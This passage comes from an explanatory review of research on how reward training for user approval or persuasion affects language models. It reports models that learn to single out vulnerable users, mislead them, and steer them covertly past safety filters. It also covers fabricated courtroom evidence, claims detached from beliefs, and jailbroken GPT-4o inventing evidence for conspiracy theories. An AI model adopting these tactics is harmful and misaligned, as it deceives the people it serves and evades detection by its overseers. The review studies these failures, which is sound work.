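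In a further experiment on therapy talk, most users rewarded good advice and a small share rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues gave this minority a background suggesting that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when the minority made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Any visible difference between the groups would have worked, not just gullibility, so ordinary personalization was enough for the model to learn to single out vulnerable people.

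The researchers tried to prevent the harm, with limited success. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce it in therapy conversations, even when this made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking environment it led the chatbot to stop claiming bookings it hadn't made, which users would eventually have discovered, and instead steer people away from booking, which is harder to notice.

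Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the scores were the same as before training. Safety data improved the therapy chatbot's scores without making it much safer, so a developer relying on the tests would have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers also let one therapy model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often described deceiving him for his own benefit. This comes closer to Carroll's criterion for intent than anything in a chatbot's ordinary replies. But models' written reasoning does not always reflect how they arrive at an answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this reasoning.

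### How far to trust simulated users

In most of these environments, another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and gave the ratings. More importantly, the researchers decided what the users would like. A simulated user gives a thumbs up to encouragement to take drugs because of its instructions, so the experiments cannot show how many real people would do the same. They can show how quickly a model learns to exploit such a weakness and how well ordinary tests detect the resulting behavior.

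Williams and colleagues concede that the action-advice set-up is unrealistic. Their main defence is that the simulation needs to be accurate for only a few users, since the model singles out even a very small minority. This argument is good when applied to therapy talk, where they tested it. They also cited Wen and colleagues' human study as support, but that support is weaker since the re-examination, which Carroll co-authored.

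El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran one of the few tests of whether success with a simulated audience carries over to real people. They trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. They then asked real people to choose between sales pitches written by the same model before and after training. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gains with simulated customers carried over somewhat.

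The same training increased misleading or harmful content in nine of ten combinations of model and content type, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most absolute rates were low. In the model whose pitches people judged, misrepresentation of the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, so false claims can hardly explain most of the pitches' appeal. The largest relative rise was in the other model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. El and Zou found that disinformation fell in the first model's posts.

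With simulated users, researchers can also change one trait of a population and hold the rest constant. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, used this to study what happens when a chatbot cannot see which users want validation. They trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied only the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were to blame, and treated the forum's verdict as the correct answer.

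When the training conversations did not state what each user wanted, the model became more likely to side with everyone. Each 10-point rise in the share of validation-seekers led the model to endorse 3 to 4 percentage points more of the people who were at fault. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. After training that included validation-seekers, endorsement rose by 11 points among people at fault who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who made no request. When the training conversations did state what each user wanted, the model endorsed validation-seekers almost every time, whether or not they were at fault, and was tougher on the others.

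Zhang and colleagues also separated two possible causes of the rise. Training might make a model less able to distinguish who is at fault, or more ready to take someone's side. Signal-detection theory measures the first as discrimination and the second as a threshold. Before training, the model endorsed about 34% of people who were at fault and 61% of those who were not. When half the simulated users wanted validation, training lowered the threshold by about 0.46 on the theory's scale, while discrimination stayed the same or improved slightly. As an illustration, a fall of that size with unchanged discrimination would raise the two rates to about 52% and 77%.

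Standard benchmarks missed this change as well. Other teams have released models they trained for empathy. Five of the six usable ones were also more likely than their base models to side with people who were at fault and had asked for honesty, though these models differ from their bases in other ways. A chatbot can also become more agreeable to a particular user without retraining. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile just before the user's question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

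### Claims that no longer follow beliefs

Zhang's model changed its behaviour but kept its judgement. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same split for statements of fact. The paper tries to measure bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. In its main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants a product with a certain feature. The researchers vary the chatbot's private information about the cheapest product, which may show that the product has the feature, show that it doesn't, or leave the question open.

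| Chatbot's private information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not known | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

RLHF aimed at shoppers' immediate satisfaction greatly increased claims that the product had the feature, both when the information was missing and when it showed that the feature was absent. In the first case, the claim was a confabulation, or at least an unsupported guess, and in the second it contradicted the information available to the chatbot.

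Liang's team also estimated the model's "beliefs" by asking it the question in multiple-choice form and recording the probability it gave each answer. They then computed a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between these beliefs and the model's explicit claims. The index is near 1 when claims are almost unrelated to beliefs, and near 0 when claims consistently match beliefs or, as in systematic lying, consistently contradict them. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's problem was more a lack of commitment to reporting the truth than confusion about it.

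Paltering also rose by 57.8% in the shopping task, and unverified claims rose by 55.6%. The increases were only about 4% to 10% on two other benchmarks, one covering 100 kinds of AI assistant and the other covering political questions.

The researchers then estimated how much each misleading technique harmed the evaluators' shopping decisions. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, lowered the value of the outcome by 0.49 units before RLHF and 0.89 after. Unverified claims, the closest thing here to confabulation, lowered it by 0.58 before and 0.53 after, a change small enough to be due to chance. The harm from paltering therefore nearly doubled once the model was trained to please, which is roughly what the claim of an interaction predicts. However, RLHF changed many things about the model at once, and the replies labelled as paltering after training may have differed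 from those given that label before.

### Rewarding a change of mind

Approval measures influence only indirectly. Several teams have rewarded persuasion itself, including one that tested a persuasion reward model on about 77,000 people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and Princeton University, looks most closely at how such a reward affects a model's tactics.

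Their models play the prosecutor in real trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor has three turns to persuade a larger language model acting as the judge, which states a probability of convicting after each turn. Because the evidence is fixed, an auditing model can check whether the prosecutor has added anything to it. Such additions would be harder to identify in an open debate about, say, tax policy.

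The reward is

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f

where μ₀ is the judge's belief at the start, μ₃ is the belief after the third turn, and f is a small bonus for writing in the correct format. Nothing in it concerns how the prosecutor changes the judge's mind. Some judges begin undecided, at 0.5, and others are stubborn and begin at 0.1. The prompt does tell the prosecutor: "Be honest about what you present."

Training made the models much more persuasive. With stubborn judges, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. Models trained against stubborn judges fabricated something in nearly every trial, while models trained against undecided judges did so in 73% of trials.

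Wei and colleagues classed 31 tactics as acceptable and 11 as unacceptable. The number of different unacceptable tactics per trial rose by more than 25%. Apart from fabrication, the largest increases were in misrepresenting real evidence and in what the researchers call belief coercion, where the prosecutor simply tells the judge what to believe. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house viewing or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

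To find out why, the researchers compared tactics across 8,800 sets of arguments, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and prompt. The tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts in belief included misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication, but also acceptable ones such as logical argument. The reward favoured effective tactics whether or not they were honest, and the models learned the ones that were easy to find.

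None of this is sycophancy, because the prosecutor gets no reward for agreeing with an unconvinced judge. When a listener disagrees, rewarding approval and rewarding a change of mind push a model in opposite directions, but both led models to make more things up. A chatbot trained with both rewards could flatter users who already hold the belief it promotes and pressure those who don't.

#### Did the models know that they were inventing?

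A model that fabricates a claim is deceiving if it can tell that the evidence does not support the claim, and hallucinating if it cannot. To separate the two, Wei's team collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training, then asked the models whether each claim was a true fact about the case. In one version, they asked a plain question with the evidence attached. In the other, they replayed the trial until just before the fabrication, when the judge interrupted and demanded a truthful answer for the record. If a model said a fabricated claim was true, the team counted the answer as an error and a sign of hallucination.

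The fabrications from late in training were the easiest to recognize, so they became more blatant. But later models were worse than earlier ones at recognizing the same fabrications. Both did worse during a trial than when asked plainly. The researchers conclude that the fabrications came from both sources, and that some were not deliberate.

The courtroom question is the less reliable of the two. A model trained to persuade this judge might answer "true" because that helps its case, not because it fails to recognize that it made the claim up. The plain question is less open to this objection, and the models also got worse at answering it with training. Still, a model that fails to recognize a false claim when asked about it later could have had some record that the claim was false when it wrote it.

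#### What reduced the bad tactics

Before training began, instructions listing permitted and forbidden tactics reduced the use of forbidden ones by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger. Practice on honest example arguments reduced it further. These gains mostly disappeared once training rewarded only belief change. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and then used it.

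The researchers got better results by subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each unacceptable tactic the auditing model found. With the instructions in place, this penalty cut such tactics by 56.7% in the smaller model and 55.3% in the larger. When the models were also trained on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, the cuts were 72.1% and 60.5%. Persuasiveness still rose, by 31.0% and 48.5%, but far less than the roughly 76% and 132% the models gained when belief change was the only goal. Coercive tactics fell more than distortions of fact, so invented facts were among the hardest tactics to remove.

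Teaching the models to spot fabrications made them almost perfectly accurate at it, but they kept using unacceptable tactics about as often as before. The penalty improved their behavior without making them much better at spotting fabrications.

The judges were simulated, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, and the models were small. The same model played the judge and audited the tactics, so any blind spot would affect both. A real juror might be warier of a prosecutor who tells her what she ought to believe. The fabrication counts depend less on how realistic the judge is, because they compare the prosecutor's words with a written list. But a judge who caught fabrications would have rewarded them less.

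#### A test on people

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured how persuasion training changed a model's effect on the opinions of 835 Americans. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing to write persuasive text. They then trained a version of it on persuasive arguments, and a further version on pairs of arguments in which one had changed more minds than the other. Each participant read texts on ten political questions from one of these three models, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source, and gave an opinion before and after each text. The models' texts, but not the neutral ones, drew on the reader's profile.

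| Source of the text | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy training only | 0.103 |
| Plus persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Plus pairs of better and worse arguments | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments produced a modest gain over conspiracy training alone (0.30 standard deviations). Learning from pairs added almost nothing (0.03), perhaps because the pairs came from the same set of arguments the model had already been trained on. GPT-4 persuaded people no more than the neutral text did, although it was prompted to persuade and given the reader's profile. Dalmiere and colleagues note that this result conflicts with earlier work on personalized persuasion.

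In an analysis that the researchers added after seeing the data, the gain from persuasive training was 0.146 for readers who began low on the agreement scale and 0.019 for those who began high. This fits the rival view that skill adds little when someone is already convinced, though people near the top of a scale also have little room to move. The study shows that developers can train a small model to be more persuasive to real people, but it was not preregistered, and participants read fixed texts instead of conversing. Nobody checked the texts for accuracy, so the study cannot show whether the training also made the model invent more.

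### More confabulation, or something else?

Training for influence clearly increased the amount of invention in the experiments by Liang's and Wei's teams. One way to tell whether it also changed the kind of invention is to check whether the trained model still had the truth available. In Liang's shopping task, it often did. When the researchers told the trained model that a product lacked a feature, it claimed the opposite about two times in three. Such a claim was deception where the model's multiple-choice answers show that it still represented the feature as absent. Wei's prosecutors became worse at recognizing their inventions, so some of these remained confabulation in the ordinary sense. The tasks may explain the difference, since a shopping assistant that contradicts an entry in a table has a clearer record of the truth than a prosecutor who adds a detail missing from the evidence.

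If the inventions had been plain mistakes, a model that learned to recognize them should have made fewer. Wei's models learned to recognize them almost perfectly but still used bad tactics as much as before, and only changing the reward made a lasting difference. Ordinary hallucination also depends on incentives, but a guess on a test is rewarded for being right, while the prosecutor's invented evidence is rewarded for swaying the judge, whether or not it is true.

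That is a change in kind, though a limited one. The inventions now function to influence the listener, and on Klenk's account this is enough for manipulation even if the model cannot tell that it is inventing. The trickery account also requires intent, and the only direct signs of intent are the reasoning traces, which Williams and colleagues hesitate to take at face value.

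## What makes chatbots persuasive, and what happens to their accuracy

Wei's simulated prosecutors became less truthful as they became more persuasive, but their audience was another language model. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) found a similar pattern with human audiences. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

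### How the experiments measured persuasion

Each participant first rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. Most participants then had a text conversation with a model instructed to move them towards that position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for where people started. If those who talked to a model end at 60 and the control group ends at 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. The control group allows the researchers to separate persuasion from the drift that occurs when people answer the same question twice.

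Participants could leave after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes. GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more through conversation than with a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more.

These experiments vary P in the equation for harm, and their accuracy checks measure part of T. They don't test sycophancy, because the models argued for their assigned position regardless of what the participant thought.

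### Size, training, prompts and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features that might make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect on opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Reward model picks each reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model picks each reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
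| Training on earlier persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |

The researchers measured a model's size by the amount of computation used in its initial training. Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave open models identical post-training, but size had no reliable effect among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or Grok 3 (9.05), although both are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is thought to be the same size, by 3.50 points. The researchers attribute this gain to post-training, but OpenAI's methods are not public, so nobody outside the company can say which part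 of the training produced it.

The reward model in these experiments was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the older GPT-4o. Anyone able to run a small model could therefore have matched the persuasiveness of a leading commercial system from a year earlier. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice.

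Training a model to imitate persuasive conversations added almost nothing to its persuasiveness. Dalmiere's team found the reverse. Most of their gain came from imitation, and little came from training on comparisons of better and worse arguments. Their starting model had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so it may have had more to learn from good examples.

The eight prompts included instructions to tell stories and to appeal to the participant's moral values. The information prompt, which instructed the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, was the most effective. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's values and drawing out their views at length before arguing both worked less well than the basic instruction.

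### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of these differences to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others.

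To estimate the overall role of density, the researchers predicted the number of claims from the conditions they had randomly assigned, such as the model and the prompt. These predictions explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions and 75% among the models that companies had post-trained. The percentages describe group averages, so they do not explain why one participant changed her mind and another did not. They also do not prove that adding claims makes a reply more persuasive, because a prompt that asks for facts may change a reply's length and tone too.

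In a later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) told models to keep their messages about as short as those of human debaters and delayed each one by about a minute and a half. Average message length fell from 294 words to 55, and the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models' effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well understood they felt fell by about 7. These results suggest that the models' advantage lies mainly in supplying information, though they don't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the replies were also slower and shorter.

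Other evidence supports this explanation less. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same information prompt in two experiments with 19,145 participants and found no overall gain in persuasion. The prompt helped Claude and Grok models but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points of additional support for the chatbot's side. Conversations that relied more on sources and numbers did not change opinions more. Suggestions for action, such as calling a state representative, were most closely linked to changed opinions.

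The causation behind that link may run the other way, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already persuaded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a participant's receptiveness can affect the tactics a chatbot uses. They also tested only two issues and rated how prominent the evidence was instead of counting claims. Still, GPT-5's result shows that asking for facts does not make every model more persuasive.

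Whether a chatbot that persuades people with facts does so rationally depends on why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible explanations in their 2026 paper. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. In both cases, the person is responding to reasons. But people may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case without examining the claims themselves. A chatbot that exploits this habit comes close to manipulation, in the sense of bypassing a person's reasoning. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

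### More persuasion, less accuracy

Another version of GPT-4o, with web search, scored the accuracy of each claim in the 2025 experiments from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

Most of the changes that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older version. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

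At 25 claims per conversation and 62% accuracy, the newer GPT-4o would make 15 or 16 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones. At 10 claims and 78% accuracy, it would make about 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones.

The researchers also selected the 500 conversations that their statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the experiments.

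Larger models were not always more accurate either. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. GPT-3.5, released more than two years before GPT-4.5, had an error rate about 13 points lower. But training open models on earlier persuasive conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

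An inaccurate claim in these experiments could be invented, out of date or exaggerated, and the fact-checks cannot show whether the model represented it as false. The figures therefore combine confabulation, ordinary error and possibly deception.

### Whether falsehood does the persuading

False claims might make models more persuasive, or they might be a side effect of making more claims. To find out, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points compared with the ordinary information prompt, but its effect on opinion fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

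This was a weak test because the instruction hardly changed the model's behaviour. In a conversation with 20 claims, an increase of 2.51 percentage points would mean only about half an additional inaccurate claim. The comparison across all conditions is more informative. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They conclude that inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it.

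Similarly, in the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. More worryingly, participants' ratings of whether their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also linked as closely as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

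A false claim thus seems to persuade about as well as a true one, and people rarely notice the difference. Making up claims gives little advantage to a chatbot that has plenty of good evidence. It helps much more when evidence is scarce, as it is for the woman who wants to stop her blood-pressure drug, because a model that confabulates can always invent another claim. Experiments that require chatbots to argue truthfully test this more directly.

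Information density also provides a simple mechanism for the proposed interaction. If a model makes n claims and a share f of them is false, the listener hears n × f false claims. Raising n from 10 to 30 adds one false claim if f is 5% and six if f is 30%, so the same increase in volume adds more falsehoods when the model is less accurate. In the experiments, f often rose along with n, which increases the number of false claims further. This arithmetic doesn't show how many false claims listeners believed, because the researchers measured opinions about policies and did not ask participants whether they believed each claim.

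### Why estimates of personalization differ

Giving the models information about participants added only 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the three methods tested added more than one point. The simplest method put the participant's starting opinion, and their written reasons for it, in the model's prompt. The other two used this information, along with details such as age, education and party, to train the chatbot or the reward model that chose its replies.

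Earlier work suggested that personalization mattered more. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported that ChatGPT could write effective marketing, political and health messages matched to people's psychological traits. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found the best-known large effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that people would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher with GPT-4 when it had this information than with a human who did not.

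That figure compares GPT-4 with personal information to a human without it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalization. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be chance. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with and without the information, and the original paper reported a significant difference (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced this result to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase (P = 0.07). The debates are therefore consistent with either a large benefit from personalization or no benefit.

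The two research teams also measured different outcomes, so their figures cannot be compared directly. One figure is an 81.2% rise in odds, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 64%. The other is 0.43 points on a 100-point opinion scale.

The experiments also differed in design. Salvi and colleagues assigned each participant a side to defend, and in every condition except personalized GPT-4, people tended to move further towards their assigned side. Their prompt also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. This left little room for facts, so choosing the right argument for a particular person may have mattered more. Each of the four main conditions had only 150 debates, so the estimates were imprecise. The UK experiments were much larger and compared the same models with and without personal information, so their small effect is the better estimate of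 how much personalization matters in long political conversations.

Many chatbots now have access to months of private messages, but neither team gave a model anything comparable. Personal information could also do harm without making a chatbot more persuasive, since Bhattacharjee's team found that giving a model a user's profile increases inappropriate agreement. Personalization may therefore matter more for T than for P.

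### Whether persuasive ability is growing

One way to look for growth in persuasive ability is to compare models with people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, models were more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference. Adding the studies in order of date moved the average from a slight human advantage to a tie.

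This shift is weak evidence that persuasive ability is growing. Later studies more often used conversations instead of single messages, so the shift may come from study design rather than from the models. An analysis that adjusted for such differences ranked GPT-3 models above GPT-4 models, but it used only 12 estimates, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted. Their search ended in May 2025, and the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

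In tests, newer models have been more persuasive than humans. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements and measured how many more people supported the policy position afterwards. On university tuition for illegal immigrants, four models released by mid-2025 raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in a similar setting, found no significant difference in persuasiveness between an older Claude model and humans. This suggests that newer models are more persuasive than older ones, but the results come from separate experiments.

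The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues were a harder test, with human opponents who had money at stake. Models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 competed with them to change opinions on ten UK policies. The models moved opinion 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

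Some of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but the models still beat them by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length. Much of the models' advantage therefore came from writing faster, which they could already do well before 2026.

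The models also affected how much people gave to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21.3% of the bonus, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 6.6%.

These experiments show that models outperformed skilled people in text, but they do not measure whether models are becoming more persuasive. In the first two, the models moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points, compared with 10.60 for the information prompt in the 2025 study, but the issues, control conversation and models were different. To measure growth cleanly, researchers would need to test several generations of models on the same people and issues at the same time.

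Automated tests make such comparisons easier, because another model can play the listener. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same 15 models and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The average correlation between pairs of the eight tests that gave reliable results was 0.25, and for the five most advanced models it was 0.00. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

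The tests disagreed partly because they mixed ability with willingness. In one test, a model had to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer, and its score depended on whether a simulated listener then gave that answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly because it corrected the false answer in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false answer, the listener gave that answer 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. The comparison is not quite fair, because the paragraphs in which it complied may have concerned easier claims. It still shows that a model can score low because it often doesn't comply, even if it persuades very well when it does.

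Dementaviciute and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to do better on most tests of rational persuasion. On tests of manipulation, these models often refused or corrected the falsehood. This partly supports the rival view that T will fall as models improve, since these models were less willing to argue for falsehoods. But the tests covered only explicit requests to mislead, and a model that refuses those may still go along with a user's mistaken belief.

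### Paid conversations and everyday ones

All the participants in the UK experiments were paid, and in 2026 the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people outside a study would choose to spend that long hearing a case for a policy they oppose. But no participant had a long-running relationship with the model, while people who use a chatbot for their own purposes may talk to it every day.

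The effects of a single conversation also fade. A month after the first experiment in the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. When the 2026 participants answered again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants who had another chance to donate about four and a half months after the conversation showed no remaining effect of either the model or the canvassers. Researchers have not yet established whether repeated conversations would maintain the effects or add to them.

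Political opinions are also a special case. Participants had usually heard some of the arguments before, and changing their answer had no consequences for them. A user deciding whether to stop taking a drug may know less about the subject and have much more at stake, which could make her either more cautious or more dependent on the chatbot.

The models also had an assigned goal that often conflicted with the participant's opinion. In 2026, their lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began relatively opposed to the position and 3.7 among those who began relatively favourable. The gain from Dalmiere's persuasion training followed the same pattern, though people who began favourable also had less room to move up the scale. A sycophantic chatbot mostly talks to users who already hold the belief it supports. Agreement ratings may miss the most important effects on these users,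 such as whether they become surer of the belief, stop listening to people who disagree, or act on it.

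## Experiments in which chatbots argue for false claims

Facts can support most of the political positions in Hackenburg's experiments. Conspiracy theories usually have much less true evidence behind them, so they better test what a persuasive model can do with invented evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued for or against it.

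Each participant chose a theory they were unsure about. An AI tool summarized it in one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the sentence was true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued, so belief had room to move either way. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot instructed either to promote the theory or to debunk it. In three of the four experiments, they told both chatbots to argue like a confident expert and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Participants sent four or five messages on average, then rated their belief again. The researchers didn't include a control group because people in earlier experiments had hardly changed their minds after chatting about an unrelated topic.

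The researchers fact-checked the theories in the first three experiments and found that 91% were false and 2% were true.

### Promoting and debunking a theory

The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. One used a "jailbroken" version, retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards, another used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an added instruction to argue truthfully. An AI model with web access scored the accuracy of the chatbots' claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted any claim that scored below 40 as false.

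| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, promoting | Change in belief, debunking | False claims, promoting | False claims, debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Models that were free to lie were about as effective at promoting a conspiracy theory as at debunking it. OpenAI's safeguards made no practical difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the jailbroken one. Promotion by the jailbroken model also raised belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered.

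Debunking produced large changes in belief more often than promotion did, a difference the averages don't show. In the experiment with the jailbroken chatbot, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, and promotion moved 7% that far. Promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to give one up almost entirely.

The standard model was allowed to invent evidence both when promoting a theory and when debunking one, but false claims were five times as common when it was promoting. When debunking, it had real evidence to use, and permission alone did not lead it to invent much.

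### Why people preferred the promoting model

Participants rated the promoting model more highly than the debunking one. In the experiment with the jailbroken model, they gave the promoting model 6.15 out of 10 for telling them something new and the debunking model 5.14. They also rated the promoting model's arguments stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 against 3.84, and found it more collaborative. Trust in generative AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and 0.37 after debunking. The standard model produced the same pattern of ratings, though the difference in trust could have been due to chance. In both experiments, people judged the two models about equally unbiased, although roughly a quarter of the promoting model's claims were false.

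Agreement alone might explain some of the promoting model's good ratings and extra trust, as the rival view would predict, so these ratings do not show that people prefer invented evidence. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the promoting model affirmed something they half believed, while the debunking model challenged it. Costello and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the promoting model seemed more collaborative. They also suggest that claims which contradict expectations may feel more informative. To separate the effect of agreement from that of invented evidence, an experiment would need a chatbot that affirmed the theory without offering any evidence.

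### One conversation about chemtrails

Before talking to the standard GPT-4o model, one participant was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals released from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the theory and invented evidence for it. The participant first remarked that the chemicals seemed to affect more than behaviour, and later wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. After the conversation, the participant was 99% confident in the theory.

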